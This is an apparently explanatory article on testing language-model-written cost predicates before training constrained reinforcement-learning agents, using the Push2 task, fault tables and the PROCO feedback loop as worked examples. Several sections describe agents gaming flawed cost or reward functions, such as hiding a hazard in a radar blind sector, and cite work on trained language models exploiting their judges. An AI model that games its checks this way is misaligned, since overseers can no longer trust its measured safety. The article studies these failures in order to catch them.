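# Testing and verifying language-model-generated cost predicates before agent training

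## What is a generated cost predicate, and when does it match its rule?

A cost predicate is a function that takes a description of a situation and returns 1 if the situation breaks a given rule and 0 if it does not. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, engineers use cost predicates to mark what the program must avoid. They usually write these functions by hand. In a newer approach, a person states the rule in ordinary English, a large language model turns it into a few lines of code, and the learning program trains with that code. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) believed their paper, *E2CFD*, was the first to do this for safety costs.

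The learning program receives only the ones and zeros that the code outputs, not the English sentence. Where the code differs from the sentence, the program learns the rule as coded. This is a reason to check the code before training, when fixing a mistake may mean editing one line.

### Rewards, costs and a limit

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent, and it acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment has a state, which is the complete set of facts about it, such as where every object is, how fast it moves, and what it touches. The agent usually receives only part of this information, in an observation from its sensors. It then takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher the better it does its task. Training adjusts the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) to increase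 the expected return (the sum of rewards).

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and keeps a separate account of it. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a suite of simulated safety tasks, set out the standard form. With one rule it is

$$\max_{\pi} \; J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right]$ is its expected return, $J^C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps a little less weight. If the cost is always 0 or 1 and we ignore the discount, the total cost is simply the number of steps on which the agent broke the rule. Ji and colleagues used a limit of 25 in their experiments, so in an episode of 1,000 steps the agent may break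 the rule on 25 of them. Others allow none. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, set $d = 0$.

The cost function strongly affects what the agent learns to do. In one task from Ji and colleagues, a four-legged robot earns reward for running fast, and a one-line cost function returns 1 whenever the robot exceeds a speed limit. A standard algorithm that ignored the cost reached a return of about 5,900 with a total cost of 944. Adding a penalty whose weight adapts to the cost cut the return by nearly half, to about 3,200, and reduced the total cost to 5. This cost function was hand-written and correct, but the algorithm would enforce an incorrect one in the same way.

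### From a sentence to a function

Xue and colleagues give the model the prohibition in plain language, a description of what each number in the observation means, and an instruction to write a Python function called `get_cost(observation)` that returns 0 for a safe observation and 1 otherwise. Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Do That!*, use a similar template for robot navigation. A typical rule keeps a cleaning robot away from a hot fireplace, and the prompt gives the fireplace's position, its heat intensity, how fast the heat falls off and the highest safe level. The model writes a function that takes a point in space and returns true if the point is forbidden. This is the same kind of function as `get_cost`, though a path planner uses it rather than a learning agent.

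Not every generated cost function is a predicate. Wang and colleagues also show the model the environment's original reward and cost code, and what comes back is a numerical term that they add to the reward as a penalty. A yes-or-no function is easier to check, because on any given state there are only two possible answers and one of them is wrong. (One can also skip code altogether and train a neural network to label states, a learned cost classifier.)

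### The Push2 task

The running example is Push2, a task in Safety-Gymnasium, because Xue and colleagues print their whole exchange with the model for it. A small robot has to push a box to a goal. According to the task's documentation page, *Push*, the floor also holds four hazards, which are danger zones the robot can drive into, and four solid pillars. The robot earns reward for approaching the box, moving it towards the goal and getting it there.

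Under the rule text, being within 0.3 metres of a hazard or in contact with a pillar is unsafe. Xue and colleagues describe contact as "being very close to the pillar".

The observation contains no coordinates. For the simplest robot, called Point, it holds 12 values from the robot's own motion sensors and then four sets of 16 radar readings, one set each for the goal, the hazards, the pillars and the box. Each reading covers a sector of 22.5 degrees around the robot and measures closeness:

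$$r = \frac{3 - \text{distance}}{3}$$

with distance in metres. An object 3 metres away gives 0, and so does an empty sector. The 0.3 metres in the rule text becomes $r = (3 - 0.3)/3 = 0.90$, and since closer objects give larger readings, "within 0.3 metres" turns into "0.90 or more".

Here is a predicate for the rule, shortened from the first of several versions that the model returned:

```python
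def get_cost(obs):
    hazard = obs[-48:-32]    # the 16 hazard readings
    pillar = obs[-32:-16]    # the 16 pillar readings
    unsafe = max(hazard) >= 0.90 or max(pillar) >= 0.85
    return 1 if unsafe else 0
```

The square brackets select a range of the observation, with positions counted from the end. The pillar threshold of 0.85, which corresponds to 0.45 metres, came from the model and does not appear in the rule text.

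Now take two states and work them through.

- **State A.** The robot is 0.24 metres from the nearest hazard and 1.5 metres from the nearest pillar. The largest hazard reading is (3 − 0.24)/3 = 0.92 and the largest pillar reading is 0.50. Since 0.92 is above 0.90, the function returns 1. The rule forbids this state, so the answer is right.
- **State B.** The nearest hazard is 0.54 metres away and the nearest pillar 1.2 metres. The readings are 0.82 and 0.60, both below their thresholds, and the function returns 0. That is right too, at least on the obvious reading of the rule.

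### Missed violations and wrongful flags

A predicate can miss a violation, returning 0 for a state the rule forbids, or raise a wrongful flag, returning 1 for a state the rule allows. It would miss the violation in state A if the model had written 0.95, which corresponds to 0.15 metres, instead of 0.90. For a wrongful flag, suppose a pillar has a radius of 0.2 metres and the robot one of 0.1, so that they touch when their centres are 0.3 metres apart. If the robot passes with its centre 0.42 metres from the pillar's, the two don't touch, but the reading is 0.86 and the function above returns 1. This is a wrongful flag if "contact" means touching.

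Write $c^*(s)$ for the answer that the rule gives on state $s$ and $\hat{c}(s)$ for the answer that the code gives. A missed violation is a state with $c^* = 1$ and $\hat{c} = 0$, a wrongful flag is one with $c^* = 0$ and $\hat{c} = 1$, and either one is a counterexample to the claim that the code matches the rule. The two errors pull the agent's account in opposite directions:

$$J^{c^*}(\pi) = J^{\hat{c}}(\pi) + M(\pi) - W(\pi)$$

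where $M$ and $W$ are the expected (discounted) numbers of missed violations and wrongful flags that the agent runs into. Training controls only the first term on the right. An agent with a measured cost of 20 against a limit of 25 looks fine, but if it also collects 15 missed violations and 2 wrongful flags, its true cost is 33.

The formula also shows that errors count only on states that the agent visits. In one navigation scenario, Seffo and colleagues told the model that the robot should stay out of the kitchen while an animal was inside, and the generated function marked a region around the kitchen entrance. Their account suggests that it left the rest of the kitchen unmarked. Such a function would miss almost every violation if it were read as a predicate for "in the kitchen". Yet the planner could find no way through the door, so the robot never reached a state on which the function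 was wrong. If the robot started in the middle of the kitchen, the same code would fail completely. So a predicate matches its rule when it has no counterexample among the states that the agent can reach, and those states change with the starting position and with anything else that opens a new route.

Some wrongful flags are deliberate. Xue and colleagues ask the model to be "a little more conservative" than the rule text and to flag near-violations as well. They train on recorded data with few or no violations, and they worry about states that are still safe but from which the robot can no longer avoid a violation. Widening the forbidden zone brings the flagged states closer to these states, which makes them easier to identify. A checker needs to know how much margin the designers wanted to tell deliberate flags from bugs.

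### Three gaps

When a trained agent does something its designers wanted to forbid and the predicate returns 0, the fault can lie in any of three places.

One gap is between the code and the rule text. The code may have the wrong threshold, reverse a comparison, or use the box's readings instead of the pillars'. In principle, anyone who has both the code and the rule text can find such a fault.

The rule text can also differ from what its author meant. For example, "within 0.3 metres of a hazard" could refer to the distance from the hazard's centre or from its edge. In State B, the robot is 0.54 metres from the centre. If the hazard has a radius of 0.3 metres, the robot is only 0.24 metres from the edge, so State B breaks the rule under the edge reading but not the centre reading. The simulator assigns a cost when the robot enters a hazard, so Xue and colleagues most likely meant the centre.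 The pillar clause is even less clear because it uses one of two different conditions, touching a pillar and being very close to one, to explain the other.

A generated predicate can also be wrong because the observation doesn't fully describe the true state. Push2, for example, has no contact sensor. Xue and colleagues tell the model that a robot touching a pillar still gets a radar distance above zero, because the pillar has width. If two pillars have different widths, the same reading could mean contact at one and a gap at the other, so no function of that reading alone can be right about both. Xue and colleagues met the problem in practice with Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with a speed limit. The observation holds the speed at the end of each step, but the violation may happen during the step. One generated function used a threshold 5% below the limit, which made it stricter than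 the rule, but it still returned 0 on 2 of 100 recorded violations.

Tests and code reviews mainly address the first gap. They compare the function's output with what the rule text requires, so any fault in the rule text carries over to their results. A test that uses a made-up observation also can't compare that observation with the true state. Checks against recorded or simulated states can expose the observation gap, as the Walker2d data did, but closing it may require a better sensor or a wider margin.

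### The oracle problem

Even for the first gap, a test needs more than an input. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies from general software testing, Mughal and Bilal (2026) divide a test into an input, the program, its output, and an oracle, which determines whether the output is correct. Their example is a function that should return true for leap years. Given 1900, it returns false, which is correct because 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400. The oracle needs a source for that correct answer. For many programs, the correct answer is hard to obtain, which software engineers call the oracle problem.

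Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by the authority behind the answer and find seven kinds. The table applies them to the Push2 predicate.

| Source of the right answer | What it means for Push2 | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification | 0.24 m is within 0.3 m, so expect 1 | A rule text that misstates the author's intention |
| The code under test | Run the predicate and record its output as correct | Every fault already in the code |
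| A separate implementation | Compare with a function someone else wrote | Mistakes that both share |
| An earlier version | Compare with last week's predicate | Faults older than the change |
| A model's own knowledge | Ask a model, without the rule text, if the state looks unsafe | The model's own errors, with no document to settle a dispute |
| A person's judgement | Ask the rule's author about this state | Human slips, and all the states nobody asked about |
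| Basic good behaviour | Expect no crash, and only 0 or 1 | Any wrong 0 or wrong 1 |

Just over half of the studies in the review used no specification, but a generated cost predicate can be checked against its rule text, which exists before the code does. Simulators often have a separate implementation to compare with as well. For example, the software library OmniSafe (2023) contains a hand-written hazard predicate for a sister task of Push2. That predicate uses the objects' coordinates and does not use the radar. Outside benchmarks, there is usually no such implementation, because someone who already had a trusted cost function would have little reason to generate another.

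Letting a language model supply the expected answers as well is risky, judging by evidence from general software. In *Nexus* (2025), researchers had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write unit tests from plain-language descriptions, then traced each faulty test to its cause. On six of seven benchmarks, 80% to 91% of the faults were in the expected output and the rest were in the input. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) reports that outputs proposed by two small open models agreed with a panel of accepted programs 44% and 59% of the time on one set of tasks, and 28% and 50% on another. These figures probably overstate the problem for cost predicates, because the models are small and a programming task can have any number of possible outputs, whereas a predicate has two. But random guessing gets a two-way answer right half the time, so a high rate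 of agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy for a predicate than for a programming task.

A model that reads the code before writing the test can also copy the code's errors into the test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments in which generated tests tended to capture what a program does rather than what its author intended. For the faulty predicate containing 0.95, such a test would list 0 as the correct answer for State A and miss the fault. Withholding the code seems to help. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) had models derive expected answers from written requirements alone, and the answers agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program.

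Even when the tester can't see the code, the test can share the code's mistake if both come from the same wrong description of the observation. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Objects* gives this radar's reading as distance divided by maximum distance, which is the reverse of the formula in Xue and colleagues' prompt and in OmniSafe's source code. Suppose an engineer copies the documentation's version into the prompt, and the model writes a predicate that returns 1 when the smallest hazard reading is 0.10 or less. A tester working from the same page encodes State A as 0.08 and State B as 0.18, fills the empty sectors with 1, and sees both tests pass. In the simulator, however, empty sectors read 0. In OmniSafe's version of the radar, each object raises at most three of the 16 readings, so four hazards always leave at least four readings at zero, and the predicate returns 1 on every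 state the robot can reach. The tester's expected answers were correct, but the inputs were wrong. One observation taken from the running simulator, with the robot far from every object, would have exposed the mistake.

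## Which mistakes occur, and what do they do to a trained agent?

Most faults in a generated cost predicate involve a single line, and the program usually still runs normally. The table sorts them into nine kinds, using the Push2 rule. The correct test, from the predicate shown earlier, is `max(hazard) >= 0.90 or max(pillar) >= 0.85`, where larger readings mean closer objects.

| Mistake | Faulty code | Effect |
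|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | `max(hazards) >= 0.90` | No variable has the name `hazards`, so Python stops with an error |
| Reversed comparison | `max(hazard) <= 0.90` | Ignores the robot inside a hazard and flags it nearly everywhere else |
| Wrong slice | `hazard = obs[-16:]` | Reads the box's radar, so it ignores hazards and flags the robot for being near the box it has to push |
| Wrong unit or encoding | `max(hazard) >= 0.3` | Compares a reading with a distance in metres; a reading of 0.3 means 2.1 metres, so the forbidden zone is seven times too wide |
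| Wrong boundary | `max(hazard) >= 0.95` | Flags the robot only within 0.15 metres |
| Dropped clause | `unsafe = max(hazard) >= 0.90` | Touching a pillar costs nothing |
| "And" for "or" | `max(hazard) >= 0.90 and max(pillar) >= 0.85` | Flags the robot only when it is near a hazard and a pillar at once |
| Wrong time scope | `near_now and not near_before` | Charges for entering a hazard but not for staying there |
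| Missing quantity | `touching = max(pillar) >= 1.0` | Stands in for a contact sensor, but a reading of 1 needs a distance of zero, which the pillar's width prevents |

The size of an edit is a poor predictor of the size of the error it causes. Changing the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 stops the predicate from flagging the ring between 0.15 and 0.30 metres from the hazard's centre, which is three quarters of the forbidden area. Writing `>` instead of `>=` changes the result only at exactly 0.30 metres.

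Whether an error causes missed violations or wrongful flags can also depend on the rule. A dropped clause in Push2 causes missed violations, but dropping the animal condition from the kitchen rule in the previous section causes wrongful flags whenever no animal is inside.

Rewriting the code may not fix a missing quantity, which is the observation gap described in the previous section. Xue and colleagues list this gap as a limit of their method. Engineers can plant the other kinds of fault in a correct program, creating mutants, to measure how many a check catches.

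### Counts from generated reward code

The available counts of mistakes come from reward functions rather than cost predicates. A language model writes both as short functions from a task description, but a reward function returns a number, while a cost predicate returns only true or false.

Wei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o write 600 reward functions for trucks that save fuel by driving in convoys. Of these, 55 (9%) failed to run. There were 34 semantic errors, mostly variables that did not exist, 15 syntax errors such as missing brackets, and 6 errors during execution, mainly divisions by zero. The researchers then made the model answer questions about the simulator's code before writing anything: which packages it uses, what the states and actions are, how trucks interact, and which variables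 matter for the task. After that only 4 of 600 functions failed, all on syntax. (Missing brackets turn up in cost code too. The last Walker2d function that Xue and colleagues print lacks a closing parenthesis and would not run as it stands, though this may be a typesetting slip.)

These figures include only crashes. In one of the truck tasks, the instructions were to ignore time, but the best function in the first batch still contained a term for time. Because the function ran, it would count as correct by this measure.

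Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, also looked at errors in meaning. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They describe two common failures and a rarer one but don't give frequencies. In "reward flooding", small repeated bonuses outweigh the reward for finishing the task. The other common failure is a misunderstanding of the environment, such as using the wrong number for an action or reading an undocumented data field. More rarely, the bonuses are too small to guide the agent.

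Flooding and weak bonuses are errors of size, which a yes-or-no predicate can't make. Misread numbers and fields can still occur in predicates, as wrong slices and wrong encodings. A fuller prompt seems to help with these. When Wang, Tang and colleagues listed every action number and every available field, none of the accepted functions from Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro used an invalid action or an undocumented field. But the check was automatic and covered only names and numbers, so it would not detect a valid action number in the wrong place.

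In the same experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 80 accepted functions and 29 rejected attempts. The software could not extract a function from 14 of the rejected replies. Another 11 imported a forbidden library, 3 returned the wrong kind of result, and 1 used an undefined name. The two Claude models had no rejected attempts. So the share of attempts that fail outright ranges from zero to about a quarter, depending on the model and the prompt.

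Neither paper reports how often generated functions run but compute the wrong thing. Counting these errors requires an oracle that gives the correct output, whereas crashes can be counted just by running the code. Crashes are also less costly, because most of them appear on the first call. A division by zero can be an exception, since it may occur only in a particular state and could stop a training run halfway through.

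### How a rare miss becomes common behaviour

Training can be very consistent in what it makes of a faulty function. On a MiniGrid task with a key and a door, Wang, Tang and colleagues trained ten agents on one generated reward, changing only the random seed. The agents' success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. When they kept the seed and swapped in ten different generated rewards, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. One reward for this task paid 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and collect it, reaching the goal about 5% of the time. (On simulated walking robots, chance in training mattered more.)

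The same thing can happen with a cost predicate, except that the agent collects its ordinary reward in unsafe places that the predicate fails to flag. Suppose the model writes `obs[-48:-33]` for the hazard readings instead of `obs[-48:-32]`. The slice now holds 15 readings instead of 16, so the predicate misses hazards in a 22.5-degree sector just to one side of straight ahead. If the robot faces in random directions, about one hazard violation in 16 falls in that sector, and a test on such states would show that the predicate catches 94% of the violations.

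Suppose we train an agent with this predicate and a limit of 25. Each row below shows one way of getting the box to the goal, and the numbers are invented.

| Behaviour | Return | True cost | Cost under the faulty predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go around the hazards | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross a hazard, facing any direction | 26 | 60 | 56 |
| Cross it with the hazard mostly in the blind sector | 25 | 60 | 10 |

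With a correct predicate, only the detour stays within the limit. With the faulty one, an ordinary crossing still exceeds the limit, but the agent can turn so that the hazard sits in the blind sector for 50 of the 60 steps. The measured cost is then 10 and the reward is higher than on the detour, so this is the best behaviour that the limit allows. The share of violations that the predicate misses rises from 6% to 83%, although the code is the same. The agent needs no information about the bug to reach this behaviour, because training reinforces any small change of heading that lowers the measured cost without losing much reward, and enough of these changes lead to the third row.

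An agent will exploit a gap in the cost predicate only if doing so increases its reward. The robot can drive through hazards, so a hazard that the predicate doesn't penalize is a shortcut. Pillars are solid, so the robot gains little by driving at one. If the code omits the pillar clause, the agent will probably stop taking care around pillars, but it has no reason to seek them out.

Wrongful flags mostly reduce the agent's return. If the hazard threshold is 0.80, the forbidden zone extends to 0.6 metres and may block the detour. The agent then has to take a longer route, which breaks no rule but gives a return of perhaps 17. By the formula in the previous section, an agent that meets the limit on measured cost also meets it on true cost, as long as the predicate misses no violations. The guarantee fails when the predicate flags so much that no behaviour can meet the limit. The agent's behaviour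 then depends on the training algorithm.

Xue and colleagues provide some direct evidence for cost predicates, because they also trained agents on predicates written without their usual request for extra caution. Averaged over 17 tasks, dropping the request raised the reward score from 0.14 to 0.17 and the cost score from 0.60 to 1.51. In Push2 with the Point robot, the cost rose from 0.30 to 3.98 and the reward did not improve. In HalfCheetah, a running robot with a speed limit, the cautious predicate's extra flags lowered the reward from 0.81 to 0.48, while the cost was zero either way. This comparison measures the effect of moving the boundary rather than of a bug, since a predicate without a margin may still match the rule text.

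*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that costs from a learned predictor led to a safer policy. The paper's explanation is that the predictor may wrongly flag risky but allowed actions, which makes the agent more cautious.

### Sudden failures in older work on rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when increasingly capable agents train on a flawed reward. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one, varying network size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. Five of the nine flawed rewards led to a drop in the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

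One of the sudden failures involved cars merging onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the flawed reward favored high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the car they controlled. Networks above a certain size stopped it on the ramp instead. The cars on the highway, which outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. But the people on the ramp were stuck, and the average commute got longer.

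The type of flaw seems to have mattered. Only one of the four rewards with the right goals but the wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing in too small an area. Nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but faulty cost predicates look more like the second group. A dropped clause resembles the pandemic reward that left out political cost, and a blind sector resembles the traffic reward that measured speed only near the merge.

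In most of their cases, the flawed reward and the true reward were strongly correlated, so good agreement on ordinary behaviour did not rule out a failure. Some failures appeared only once the network was large enough. A flawed predicate may therefore pass a trial run with a small agent simply because the agent isn't yet skilled enough to exploit the flaw. In the blind-sector example, the agent would have to control its heading quite precisely to do so.

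### Why do language models tolerate bad verifiers?

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite. They trained small language models (up to 8 billion parameters) on medical, legal and financial questions. A second language model, the verifier, graded each answer against a list of criteria, and its grades became the reward. Three expensive models served as the reference for both the verifiers and the trained models.

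Verifiers that disagreed with the reference fairly often still produced good students. For example, students trained with Gemma 4 26B as the verifier, which cost about 1% as much as reference grading, scored on average only one point out of 100 below those trained with the best verifier in each comparison.

This tolerance had limits, as training with the weakest verifier, LFM2 24B, left the smallest student well below where it had started. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same agreement score on the hard medical questions, about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet training with Gemma 4 26B gave one of the best results there, while training with Qwen3 8B left the student worse than no training at all. Plesner and colleagues ran no controlled repeats, so chance may have played a part. Still, the overall error rate clearly did not determine the outcome.

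A likely explanation is the difference between random noise and a systematic hole. Suppose a verifier flips each pass or fail with probability $\rho$, regardless of the answer. If an answer truly deserves a pass with probability $r$, its expected reward is

$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,r$$

For any $\rho$ below one half, better answers still receive higher rewards on average. The noise weakens the signal but gives the model nothing to exploit. This fits an earlier experiment that Plesner and colleagues cite, in which random errors in up to 20% of the rewards for programming tasks lowered performance by about one point. In contrast, the rewards that Pan and colleagues built were wrong in the same way every time, so an agent could learn where the errors were and exploit them.

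Real verifiers fall in between. Their errors are not random, but they are spread over many criteria (about 12 per answer in one sample of the medical questions), and a model gains little by exploiting an error on any one of them. This account is plausible but untested. Plesner and colleagues did not examine which errors harm training or run a dedicated test for exploitable biases. They also cite other work in which trained models learned to exploit a judge.

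The result probably doesn't carry over to cost predicates, for two reasons. A cost has to stay under a limit, so its level matters as well as its ranking. Take an episode of 1,000 steps with a limit of 25, and let the predicate give the wrong answer at random on a share $\varepsilon$ of the steps. If the agent truly breaks the rule on $V$ steps, the expected measured cost is

$$1000\,\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,V$$

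At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the agent can commit only 5 real violations and stay within the limit. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$ a perfectly safe agent has a measured cost of 30, so no behaviour meets the limit. An error rate that barely affects a language model's reward can therefore make a constrained task impossible, unless the designers know the rate and raise the limit to match.

The other reason is that code always gives the same answer for the same observation, so its mistakes are repeatable rather than random, and the agent can find them. The agent could even exploit the Walker2d speed mismatch, which looks like noise in recorded data, by learning to run fast during a step and slow down by the end of it.

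Two predicates that both score 80% on a test set of recorded violations can lead to very different true costs. If a predicate misses 20% of violations at random, an agent that keeps its measured cost at 25 commits about 31 violations. If the missed 20% all lie in one region where the reward is high, the agent can spend the whole episode there, and the true cost can reach 1,000.

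## How do published systems check cost code before training?

Published systems check generated cost code by running it, having a person read it, comparing its output with recorded data, or looking at what an agent or planner does with it. None of the papers on the four systems in this section reports a detection rate (the share of faulty functions that a check rejects) or describes building the set of functions with known faults needed to measure one. They mostly report the robot's final performance, which depends on much more than the check.

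### Comparing the code with recorded data

The most thorough of these checks is part of PROCO, the system that Xue and colleagues built. PROCO learns from recordings alone and never lets the robot practise. For each task, the researchers removed all violations from the recordings and kept 100 of them aside to test the cost function. The check then works like this:

1. The language model writes `get_cost` from the rule text and the description of the observation.
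2. The software runs the function on the 100 violations. It has to return 1 on every one of them.
3. If it does, the software runs it on the safe recordings. It has to return 1 on between 10% and 30% of those.
4. If the function fails either test, the software adds the measured percentage to the prompt and asks the model for a new version.
5. If no version passes within ten queries, the software takes the one with the best score on the violations and a safe share as close as possible to the target range.

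This is cheap. On one of the tasks, ten full rounds took 0.20 hours, compared with 1.88 hours for training the agent.

A function that matched the rule perfectly would fail step 3, because the rule allows every one of those safe states and the function would flag none of them. The Push2 code shows how this requirement works in practice. Each threshold below is a radar reading, with the matching distance in brackets.

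| Version | Hazard threshold | Pillar threshold | Safe samples flagged | Feedback to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 (0.30 m) | 0.85 (0.45 m) | 2% | Be a little more conservative |
| 2 | 0.80 (0.60 m) | 0.75 (0.75 m) | 40% | Too conservative |
| 3 | 0.85 (0.45 m) | 0.80 (0.60 m) | No figure printed | None, this is the final version |

Version 1 is the predicate from the first section, and its hazard threshold matches the rule text. It must have flagged all 100 violations, because the software measures the safe share only after a function has passed that test. The loop still rejected this version. The model then changed the two thresholds twice but not the logic. The final hazard zone has a radius of 0.45 metres instead of 0.30, so its area is 2.25 times what the rule requires. The final function returns 1 for a robot 0.40 metres from a hazard, even though that robot breaks no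 rule.

For State B from the first section, with a hazard 0.54 metres away, version 1 returns 0, version 2 returns 1, and version 3 returns 0 again. The model was in effect doing a rough line search over two numbers. A short script could have done the same, and Xue and colleagues note that a human expert could write the function and refine it with the same feedback.

### When a faithful function fails

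On Walker2d, where the speed limit is 2.3415, the code failed the other test because the observation includes only the speed at the end of a step. The first threshold, 5% below the limit (about 2.22), caught 98 of the 100 violations. The model then widened the margin to 10% (about 2.11), which caught 99, and finally to 15% (about 1.99). Xue and colleagues report no score for the 15% margin.

Based on these scores, the robot's speed at the end of the step was between 2.11 and 2.22 in one of the two violations that the first version missed, and below 2.11 in the other. A function that copied the rule text exactly, with a threshold of 2.3415, would have missed both and perhaps others. The code translated the rule correctly, so the only available fix was to make it stricter than the rule, by enough to cover the gap in the observation.

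The feedback included the percentage and a request for a little more caution, but not the samples that the function had missed, so the model had to guess how much margin was needed. With the samples' two speeds, it could have picked a sufficient threshold immediately. The speeds would also have been a hint that the problem was in the data and not in its code.

### Why PROCO wants wrongful flags

The extra margin serves a purpose in PROCO that it would not serve in every system, because PROCO's cost function labels predicted states. The recordings contain no violations, so PROCO trains a second model to predict the robot's next state and uses the predictions to find actions that would lead to a violation.

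Predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. Let $h(s_t)$ be a violation score for the state after $t$ steps, positive if the cost function flags the state and zero or below otherwise. Xue and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the error in its expected value obeys

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[h(s_t)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{predicted}}[h(s_t)]\,\right| \le t\,K\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ limits the prediction error at each step and $K$ describes how strongly the violation score depends on the states. The bound grows with $t$, so it helps if trouble shows up after few steps. In practice they predict only one step ahead. When they tried five steps, the average cost score went from 0.60 to 4.41, with the damage concentrated in the navigation tasks, where the predictions are less accurate.

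The system looks only one step ahead, so it treats a state as dangerous only if the function flags the next one. If the function flagged only states that break the rule, the warning would come too late for a robot that needs several steps to brake. The system adds further caution by using five prediction models and counting a violation if the function flags the next state predicted by any of them.

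An ordinary constrained agent that practises in a simulator needs this less, because it can run into real violations and learn which states lead to them. For such an agent, the 10% to 30% requirement would mostly block allowed routes. An engineer who wanted a faithful predicate would have to replace that requirement with an upper limit near zero.

The margin in metres that meets the requirement also varies between datasets, because the range is set as a share of the recorded samples. A function may need a very wide zone to flag 10% of the safe samples if the recorded robot mostly stayed far from hazards, but only a small margin if it often drove close to them.

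### What the feedback rounds achieved

Xue and colleagues trained agents on 17 tasks with different limits on the number of feedback rounds. They scaled costs by 10 and called an agent safe if its score was at most 1, so a "safe" agent may still break the rule on around ten steps of an episode. The last column below gives a count from their results for each task.

| Maximum feedback rounds | Average reward score | Average cost score | Safe tasks out of 17 |
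|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.35 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

This is the best available evidence that checking cost code before training improves the trained agent. The cost fell by more than half and the reward hardly changed. Most of the gain came after the first round, which fits the printed examples, where the model needed at least two revisions.

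The gain was uneven, though. More than half of it came from four tasks in which the robot has to press the right button. On four of the five speed-limit tasks, the cost was already close to zero without feedback. On Push2 with a car-like robot, the cost went from 1.19 without feedback to 2.64 with one round and 3.77 with five, before dropping to 0.04 with ten. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, and some of the standard deviations are as large as the averages. For example, without feedback, the Point robot's cost on an easier pushing task was 2.17 with a standard deviation of 2.38. The overall trend is probably real, but the results for single tasks are too noisy to show what each extra round did.

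It is also unclear how much of the gain came from fixing faults. The loop requires both caution and correctness, and more caution alone would lower the cost. In the comparison from the previous section, dropping only the request for caution left the average cost about as high as running no loop at all. Requiring the code to flag all 100 violations, with no target for the safe samples, would help separate the two effects, but the paper does not report such an experiment.

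The choice of language model still mattered with the loop in place. Agents trained with functions from GPT o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had average costs of 0.60 and 0.61, compared with 0.97 for DeepSeek R1. This gap suggests that passing the check is not enough to make a function good, although some of the gap may be chance and some functions may have entered training through the fallback in step 5.

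An agent can improve while its code moves further from the rule, as in Push2, where the final function is further from the rule text than the first version was. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports something similar for reward code. It compares systems that repeatedly train an agent and ask a model to revise the reward, and measures the distance between each generated reward and the benchmark's own reward, where 0 means that both lead to the same best behaviour. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in one case and rose in ten. On those tasks, it also had almost no correlation with how well the trained agent did. This is less worrying for rewards than it would be for a rule that someone wants enforced as written, because many different rewards can produce the same good behaviour.

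### Which faults would the loop catch?

Neither printed example contains an ordinary coding mistake, such as a wrong slice, so they don't show the loop catching one. But we can work out how the loop would handle some of the faults from the previous section. The table assumes the rest of the Push2 function is correct.

| Fault | What the loop would measure | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard threshold of 0.95 | Misses violations between 0.15 and 0.30 m | Rejects it |
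| One blind radar sector | Catches about 94% of hazard violations | Rejects it |
| Hazard threshold of 0.3, a distance used as a reading | Catches every hazard violation but flags far more than 30% of safe states | Rejects it |
| No pillar clause | Misses only violations that involve a pillar alone | Depends on the 100 samples |
| Hazard threshold of 0.85 | Catches every hazard violation and flags some safe states | May accept it |

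So the loop should be good at catching large faults. If all 100 retained violations involve hazards and the robot faces in random directions, the function with the blind sector would pass only about 0.2% of the time. The last row shows the threshold that PROCO adopted. The loop would accept the same number if it came from a misinterpretation of the rule, because the loop doesn't distinguish deliberate margins from accidental ones.

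The dropped pillar clause is harder to detect. If only 1% of the recorded violations are collisions with pillars, a random set of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time, and a function without the clause could pass. A miss is more likely if many samples come from the same drive through a hazard, since consecutive steps look almost alike. Picking some violations of each clause by hand would be an easy improvement.

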